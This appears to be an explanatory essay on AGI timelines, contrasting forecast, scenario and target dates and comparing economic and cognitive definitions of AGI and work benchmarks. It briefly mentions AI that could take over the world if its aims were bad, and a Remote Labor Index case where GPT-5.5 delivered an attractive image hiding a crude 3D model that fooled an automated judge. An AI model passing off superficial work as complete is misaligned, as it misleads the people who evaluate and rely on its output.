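# Planning for AGI by 2030 or by 2050, and how the definition of AGI changes the date

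## What a planning horizon is, and how to read a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work, unlike earlier systems that did a single task, such as playing chess or translating text. Researchers, companies and governments have never agreed on one definition, and some of the thresholds they use are much harder to reach than others. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad Timelines*, from the research group Forethought, that by early 2026 an article in *Nature* had already argued that the best existing systems qualify. Most people who plan around AGI think it is still to come, and they want to know when it will arrive because the date determines which projects are worth starting. For example, a ministry that expects AGI in four years has little reason to start a ten-year programme to train specialists.

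A planning horizon is the future date up to which, or for which, someone makes a plan. People planning for AGI now usually use a horizon of around 2030 or around 2050. Some people who use different horizons hold quite different beliefs about AI, but the dates can also differ because they serve different purposes in a plan or refer to different events. Readers need to know the purpose and the event behind each date before they can compare the two.

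### What a year can stand for

The simplest way to use a year is in a forecast, which states how likely a defined event is by then, such as "a 50% chance by 2030." A forecast should change with new evidence.

A scenario date comes from a described course of events that people use to test plans, and its writers may not consider that course the most likely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. By then, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI, had moved his even-odds year to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the scenario's co-authors, described it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the co-authors thought possible. Many news outlets nevertheless reported 2027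 as a precise prediction.

The year in the title of AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a target. The scenario is, by its own description, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually every mental task) until 2040, in a world where it would otherwise have come in 2030. Evidence that AI is moving faster may make the target harder to hit, but does not refute it. A reader who concluded from the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* that the group had added thirteen years to its forecast would have misread both.

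Targets and forecasts also get confused in a less obvious way, because a forecaster has to assume something about whether anyone will try to slow AI down. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters conceded that they had been unclear about this. Their supplementary materials implied that they adjusted for such slowdowns, while some of them explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that from then on they would forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast can be sound even if the event comes years later than the forecast year because governments intervened.

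Other planning horizons are set for reasons unrelated to AI. Budgets run for a set number of years, treaties expire or come up for review, power stations operate for decades, and governments often set goals for round years. A ministry whose energy plan ends in 2050 may reasonably ask how AGI would affect the plan. It is then planning for AGI "by 2050" because its plan ends that year, and it need not have any opinion about when AGI will arrive.

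### One forecast, taken apart

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 is a good example to learn from because he publishes the whole spread of his uncertainty and is a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. His milestone, the level of ability whose date he forecasts, is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the figures below are as Ord reported them.

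A forecast can be drawn as a curve over a line of years, with its height showing how likely each year is to be the year of arrival. The area under any stretch of the curve is the chance that TED-AI arrives in that stretch. The mode is the most likely single year, where the curve peaks. When there are dozens of candidate years, even the most likely one can be improbable. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would have arrived by then. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks TED-AI is as likely as not to have arrived, with half the area on each side. Kokotajlo's median was 2030.

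A forecast's 10th percentile is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of having arrived. The median is the 50th percentile, and the 90th is the year by which that chance reaches 90%. The span from the 10th to the 90th percentile is called the 80% interval, because it leaves out 10% of the probability at each end. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

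The curve is lopsided. The chance that TED-AI has arrived climbs from 10% to 50% between 2027 and 2030, roughly ten points a year or more. The next forty points take twenty years or longer, which is at most two points a year. Nearly every AGI forecast that Ord collected has this shape, as expected, because AGI can't arrive earlier than now but there is no limit to how late it could arrive.

The upper end of the interval is slightly uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (30 December 2025), Kokotajlo put the chance that there will still be no AGI in 2050 at 6%, which would put the 90th percentile somewhat before 2050. The two figures may concern different events, because his group uses "AGI" loosely for a set of milestones, and TED-AI comes late in that set. "Around the middle of the century" is close enough here.

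Ord also divided the curve by American presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28% of the probability, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. Kokotajlo's most likely year falls in the current term, but his most likely term is the next one, because the location of the peak depends on the width of the intervals. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the mode.

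No single year conveys this forecast well. Kokotajlo thought TED-AI would probably not exist by 2028, so giving that year alone is misleading. The median seems better, but Ord points out that almost anyone who hears "four years" will think of something like three to five, and so will miss both the one-in-ten chance of arrival within about a year and the one-in-ten chance of a wait of more than twenty-five. A planner who prepared only for the likeliest presidential term would be ignoring 65% of the probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which is about surveys of AI researchers, suggests giving two points on the distribution and, if at all possible, never the 50% year alone.

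Confusing the mode with the median has already produced misleading news. Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explained that they had compared his old mode with a newer median, and that some had also mistaken a colleague's settings on the project's website for his. He had moved his date later, but by less than that comparison implied. His mode moved about one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing the old mode of 2027 with the new median makes the change look like three or four years.

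The forecast is now out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65% in November, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The older curve is still useful for showing how both horizons can come from the same forecast. Someone who wanted the even-odds date would have read off 2030, while someone who wanted to be 90% sure that TED-AI had arrived would have read off a year around 2050 or later. They could agree on every fact and argument about AI and still choose dates twenty years apart.

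### What the date is a date of

Even if both dates are medians, they may be medians for different events. Ord's own median is 2038, eight years after the one he reports for Kokotajlo. But Ord was dating transformative AI, which he loosely describes as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if its aims were bad. Nobody can tell from the two numbers alone how much of the eight-year gap is a difference of opinion.

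Even people who follow the subject daily mean different things by an AI "timeline". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counted six events that the word may refer to, including the development of a system with some particular capability, an effect on the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Forecasters who expect long gaps between these events need to say which one they mean, though the distinction matters little to those who expect them all within a few months of one another.

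*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, offers a tidier scheme with three stages. The first is capability, which exists as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system and possibly before any test can confirm it. The second is deployment, when widely used products and workflows include the capability. The third is societal change, when the effects on, say, productivity, employment or the balance of power between states become measurable on a large scale. Language models drafted most of the text, which the authors then checked and revised.

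AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

Both forecasts can be right only if fifteen years pass between the first capable system and its effect on the labour market. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms began to adopt electric power. Fifteen years is quick by that standard. They also give reasons to distrust the comparison: software can reach its users almost at once through existing data centres, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Accepting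 both forecasts therefore requires a substantial belief about how slowly a finished technology spreads, which someone who expects AI to speed up its own adoption will not share. Separating the stages shifts part of the disagreement from when AI will be able to do the work to how long employers, regulators and customers will take to let it.

The stages also matter because different policies depend on different ones. Dangerous abilities can do harm before many people have access to them, so an agency that worries about cyberattacks needs to know when a capability will first exist. Sarma and colleagues think that labour and education policy can follow the economic change, which leaves more time to watch and adjust. Two departments of one government might therefore reasonably plan for different "AGI" dates.

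Definitions of AGI differ in a related way. An economic definition is based on the paid work a system can do, or on its effect on the economy. A well-known example is OpenAI's charter, which uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". A cognitive definition is based on a system's mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, whether or not anyone uses them for paid work. A system in a laboratory could meet a cognitive definition without having any effect on office work.

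No definition of AGI will be perfectly precise. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can usefully plan for the stretch inside the cloud, and rope themselves together for it, even though none of them can say afterward at which step they entered. The vagueness matters little when AGI is far off but more as it gets closer, so a loose definition is a bigger problem for someone planning for 2030 than for someone planning for 2050.

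Some disagreement remains even when people define their terms carefully. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. In the argument over the November 2026 forecast, for example, both sides are talking about TED-AI and the same deadline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, backs away from his earlier support for the main finding behind that forecast, that AI itself is speeding up AI research at the company Anthropic. He now thinks that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. He also denies that the finding shows how soon a system that excels at AI research would lead to one that excels at everything else. A shortage of data from other fields might delay that step.

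The choice of definition also matters for policy. In 2024 RAND exercises that had participants respond to the arrival of AGI, their policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined it and how much time they believed they had. How much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from disagreement about AI, and how much from different definitions of AGI?

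## Definitions of AGI by the work a system can do

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forecasters have to settle several details before they can put a date on AGI by this definition. "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or very good ones. The charter also sets no limit on what the system may cost, and leaves unclear whether physical work such as laying pipes counts as well as desk work such as drafting contracts.

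Other definitions fill some of these gaps in different ways. They differ over which tasks count, what share of them the system must do, and whose performance it has to beat. They also differ over how much the system may cost, whether the human standard is set at the level of a fixed year, and whether the system must be doing the work or only be able to do it.

### The wordings

Two much-quoted definitions come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded anything for which being human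 is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Only the HLMI question included the assumption that human science would continue without major disruption.

Survey respondents dated full automation of labor (FAOL) decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two definitions look almost identical. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues make this point and do not know why the dates differ so much.

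Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instruction about feasibility rules out that requirement. Their working definition of AGI resembles the OpenAI charter's, but it requires performance "at or above human level" rather than systems that outperform people, and it omits the words "highly autonomous". A system that equals a good accountant but needs supervision could therefore meet this RAND definition but not OpenAI's.

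The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

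A footnote in the same article defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This definition is harder to meet in one way, because the standard is the best human rather than the 90th-percentile professional, but easier in others, because it sets no cost limit and doesn't require the system to cover every occupation. The panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the date AGI arrives because agreement may take time.

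"Full automation of remote work" usually means that AI can do any job that a person could do from home on a computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a similar definition, under which AI "automates" non-physical work to an expert standard. It has to cover the "vast majority" of such work, and that includes complex projects lasting months. Non-physical work is a wider category than remote work because it includes jobs such as classroom teaching, which is largely non-physical but usually done in person.

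Ord defines transformative AI by its effect on the rate of progress, not by a list of tasks. A system that could double that rate but was not used would not qualify.

| Definition | Tasks that count | Share required | Human standard | Highest cost | Fixed year | Feasible or done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Most" | "Humans" | None given | None | Able to do the work |
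| HLMI | All tasks, unless being human is itself an advantage | Every task | Human workers | Below human cost | None | Feasible |
| FAOL | All occupations, with the same exception | Every occupation | Human workers | Below human cost | None | Feasible |
| LEAP | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | At least 90% in every such occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | 2025 | Commercially available |
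| Full automation of remote work, in METR's wording | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | "Vast majority" | Expert | None given | None | Unclear: "automates" could mean either |
| Transformative AI, in Ord's wording | No list | None given | Earlier rate of progress | None given | None | Done: progress is already speeding up |

Whether a definition counts physical work can by itself determine whether a system qualifies as AGI. Suppose a system does every desk job perfectly but has no robot body. It meets OpenAI's definition if desk work makes up 60% of the value of all work, but not if desk work makes up 45%. In both cases, it fails the HLMI and FAOL definitions and could satisfy the LEAP and METR ones.

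Definitions based on the share of tasks a system can do have a similar problem, because tasks are not equally important. LEAP's rule allows a system to fail at two of an occupation's twenty tasks. For an engineer, if those two tasks are inspecting a bridge and deciding whether it is safe to open, the employer still needs the engineer. A rule based on wages or hours, or one that weighted tasks by the consequences of failure, would produce a different result.

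### Four hard cases

A system could be superb at most office tasks but lose money whenever it runs a small online shop. Such a system may well be AGI under OpenAI's wording, since "most" allows for some failures, although someone could object that it is not "highly autonomous". It is not HLMI, because running a shop is a task, or FAOL, because shopkeeping is an occupation. METR's wording probably excludes it too, since running a business is a project that lasts for months. It is hard to say whether the system meets LEAP's definition. It might beat an excellent manager at ordering, pricing, bookkeeping and nine-tenths of everything else on the list, and still bankrupt the shop because it can't coordinate the work from one month to the next.

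HLMI, FAOL and LEAP all exclude a system that can do all the work but costs ten times as much as a person, while OpenAI's and METR's definitions do not. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on who is planning. A labour ministry could ignore such a system for now because few employers would buy it, but a security agency could not, because an attacker might pay ten times a hacker's salary for a system that can hack around the clock. LEAP's cost limit covers only running the model, so the employer's total cost could be far higher if people have to check everything the system produces.

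A developer might also keep a capable system to itself. Under LEAP, the system would not count until it was on sale, while HLMI and FAOL depend only on what is feasible. Transformative AI could still arrive if the developer used the system for its own research and this sped up progress enough.

A company may withhold some of a model's abilities from the version it sells. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model could break into well-defended browsers through previously unknown flaws when it ran without the usual safeguards. The version customers got at launch would refuse even to write a demonstration of such an attack. If refusals like this cover more than a tenth of a professional security tester's tasks, the product fails LEAP's definition in that occupation, and therefore fails it altogether, however good the underlying model is.

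The last case, in which jobs change once AI takes over part of them, complicates long-range forecasts. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect workers to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking as AI takes over the execution of tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, already found some changes in freelance work, with shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets for projects related to AI.

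If a definition doesn't fix a year, its standard changes over time. People who work with AI get better at their jobs, which raises the human standard. Employers also stop paying people for tasks that machines can do very cheaply, and new tasks take their place. On a strict reading of "economically valuable work", AI could keep taking over the work that was valuable last year without ever doing "most" of the work that is valuable at the time. LEAP avoids much of this problem by using human performance in 2025. Its wording mentions only performance, but the natural reading is that the tasks are also those of 2025. The drawback is that by 2050 the definition may describe jobs that hardly anyone still does.

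### The argument over Claude Opus 4.5

Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that Opus 4.5 could not do a number of useful mental tasks that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. In her view, better prompts or software around the model would not have fixed this. AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they did worse on long, open-ended projects even as they surpassed experts on one-shot tasks.

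The vending machine example is a weak objection to OpenAI's definition, because a handful of ordinary failures doesn't show that a system falls short of "most". It counts more heavily against the Wikipedia definition that Cotra also quoted, which requires a system to match people across "virtually all" cognitive tasks. Her remarks about learning and memory are a stronger objection to OpenAI's definition, because nearly every job depends on both. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the unit of work is the one-shot task or the job. Ball may have been close to right if it is the one-shot task, but Cotra was closer if it is a job that someone does for months, remembering last week's mistake.

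Cotra proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, because she had little interest in winning the argument over the word "AGI". Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips from it, construct buildings, and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She suspects that many people who believe AGI is already here would find this forecast absurd.

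The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still do the physical work in power stations, the AI population is not self-sufficient, even if robots could do that work. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about what will happen rather than about how to define a term. Her milestone is also easier to reach than HLMI in one respect, since an AI population could survive without learning tasks such as cutting hair.

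The same argument has come back with each stronger model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd settled on "impressively general, but not yet AGI". A tighter definition would only partly help. One participant in the discussion of *AGI is here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that even with a crisp definition there would be a few things the system couldn't do, and people would be tempted to dismiss them as unimportant.

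### What OpenAI and Microsoft agreed about AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft has been a major investor in OpenAI since 2019, and under their agreement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late. The definition in OpenAI's charter was much too vague to settle a dispute over whether AGI had been achieved.

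*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over time. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, but gave no test for when "pre-AGI" would end. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

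Accountants can apply a profit test, but it doesn't measure ability. A company with a popular product and few competitors could earn $100 billion from AI that fails at half of all office jobs. And a system that did every job might earn its maker little if rivals sold the same thing and drove the price down.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products until AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods lasted until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

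Two months later the companies dropped the arrangement and set two calendar dates in place of the arrival of AGI, an event that nobody could identify. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. The announcement does not contain the term AGI, and both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded that the clause was gone.

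OpenAI's charter attaches a different consequence to AGI. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise would typically take effect when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Judging that chance would require a forecast of AGI under the charter's definition, which has all the gaps that Ball and Cotra encountered. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

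### Tests of paid work

Researchers can avoid part of the argument by giving AI systems paid work and counting how often the result is good enough. In February 2026, the best model equalled or beat a human professional on 74% of the tasks in one of the main tests, but on only 4% in another.

The higher score is from GDPval, which OpenAI designed to cover a wide range of digital work. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a customer from a price list. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Expert judges compare the AI's output with a human expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie. According to Brand and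 Burnham, the model GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%.

Later models probably score well above 74%, but the most widely reported newer scores can't confirm it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on it in mid-2026, according to the newsletter issue *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. This score is an Elo rating, as used in chess, which compares models with one another and doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

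The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on commissions that freelancers had completed on Upwork. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of work and more than $140,000 in fees. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, as a 3D model and a set of realistic images. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's files are at least as good as the freelancer's. Projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, much longer than GDPval's tasks. Most call for images, video, sound or 3D models, and AI was weaker at these than at text.

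Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Within a year, scores had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released stronger models since. The tested models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length was not the main obstacle.

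Several definitions also include a cost condition, which can be checked against the published budgets. The center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the original clients had paid about $600 on average. But because only 15.8% of attempts succeeded, each acceptable project cost up to $950 (150 divided by 0.158), not counting the work of finding the acceptable ones. That maximum is about 1.6 times the freelancer's fee, which would be too expensive for HLMI but well within LEAP's limit. The actual cost is lower if some attempts used less than the full budget.

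Acceptable projects are hard to identify. The center built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover the problem.

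Neither test comes close to covering a whole job. In each, the AI receives all its instructions and files at the start and submits one finished product. It doesn't have to deal with a client who changes their mind halfway through, remember company policy, or consult a colleague. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI systems scored very high, workers would hand over more tasks, much as programmers already do, but whole professions would still be some way from being automated.

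The scores also don't measure what the definitions require. GDPval reports an average across 44 occupations, whereas LEAP requires 90% in every non-physical occupation, and an AI could have a high average but still fail half the time in one occupation. The human standards differ too. The Remote Labor Index drew on freelancers with at least 2,000 hours and $23,000 of earnings on Upwork, so they were experienced but not necessarily in the top tenth of their field. Both tests leave out physical work, so neither could show that AI had achieved HLMI or FAOL.

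To approximate a real job more closely, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background themselves, and staff held them to the standard they expect of one another. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still fell short of the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and graphics and short articles are not the most difficult work. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which lost about a third of the marks on these tasks, had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,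 a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

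## Definitions of AGI by mental ability

Cognitive definitions of AGI leave paid work aside, but the term was not so clearly separate from work at first. Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation. In 2001 Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the same phrase, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. The book's definition required a system to solve many kinds of complex problems and learn to solve new ones that were unknown to it when it was created, with no comparison to people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tell this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper.

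Researchers still use both ideas. Some compare a system with people one ability at a time, and others care mostly about how well it learns.

### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison with people. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry.

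Hendrycks and colleagues turned the phrase into a measurement using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability, such as working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and made each worth ten points out of a hundred. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

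| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
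| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the middle of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

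The framework lists tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system against it by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test, but two graders may reach different totals. The tasks leave out movement and touch, and the examples are all in English. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which most people with a college degree have not.

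The project's website still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Companies have released much stronger models since, so GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to how close the best systems are to AGI now. The scores for individual abilities remain useful because they show how uneven a model can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, because it kept almost nothing from one conversation to the next. Cotra objected to calling Claude Opus 4.5 AGI partly because of the same weakness.

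Developers can work around a model's weak long-term memory by pasting an entire project into its context window, the text it can take into account at once, or by connecting it to a searchable database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. In their view, a long context window takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They think people who mistake the workaround for the real ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

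### Average or weakest ability

A system that scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and zero on the tenth has an average of 90%, which seems close to AGI. If its overall score is instead the score of its weakest ability, it gets zero, the same score as a pocket calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average, but warn that a system with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

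Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it allows strengths to make up for weaknesses that would cripple the system in practice. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. To calculate one, raise each of the *n* scores to the power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and raise that to the power 1/*p*:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

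When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As *p* decreases toward negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The table applies four of these rules to some invented profiles and to GPT-5's published profile.

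| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities at 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 30% |

Raising one ability from zero to 30% adds only three points to GPT-5's average but 49 to its harmonic mean. Under a strict rule such as the harmonic mean, a system can therefore seem to make no progress for years and then jump when its weakest ability improves. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the average doubled while the lowest score stayed at zero, and forecasters can't safely extend either trend.

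Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (His figure for GPT-5's ordinary average is 58%, a point higher than the published total.) To keep zeros from cancelling out the other scores, he replaces them with a tiny positive number, and the results depend heavily on its size. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which matches a replacement of one millionth of full marks. No psychological finding establishes which replacement value is right, and using one hundredth instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39%.

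He also argues that 24% is more believable than 58% because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% on the same test for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, but few people would conclude from this that GPT-6.2 is 96% of the way to AGI.

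The choice of rule makes no difference when the pass mark is 100%, because a system can average 100% only if it scores 100% on every ability. The choice matters to people who want to know how near AGI is, and to anyone who would accept a lower pass mark, such as 90% or 95%. Most forecasters would accept one, since few would refuse to call a system AGI if drawing circles quickly were the only ability on the list it lacked.

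The weights matter for the same reason. Avoiding invented facts earns only four points out of a hundred, so a system that constantly made things up could still reach 96%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the framework on this ground. The list of abilities comes from established psychology, but the people applying it to machines still have to choose the weights, how to combine the scores, and when a system may use memory. The definition also doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

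A single total is most informative when models that are better at one thing are better at nearly everything. That used to be roughly true. Across four benchmarks discussed in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024. The figure fell to 64% after companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper also warns that a test that predicts people's behaviour may not predict a model's. When researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests, the ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks.

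### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

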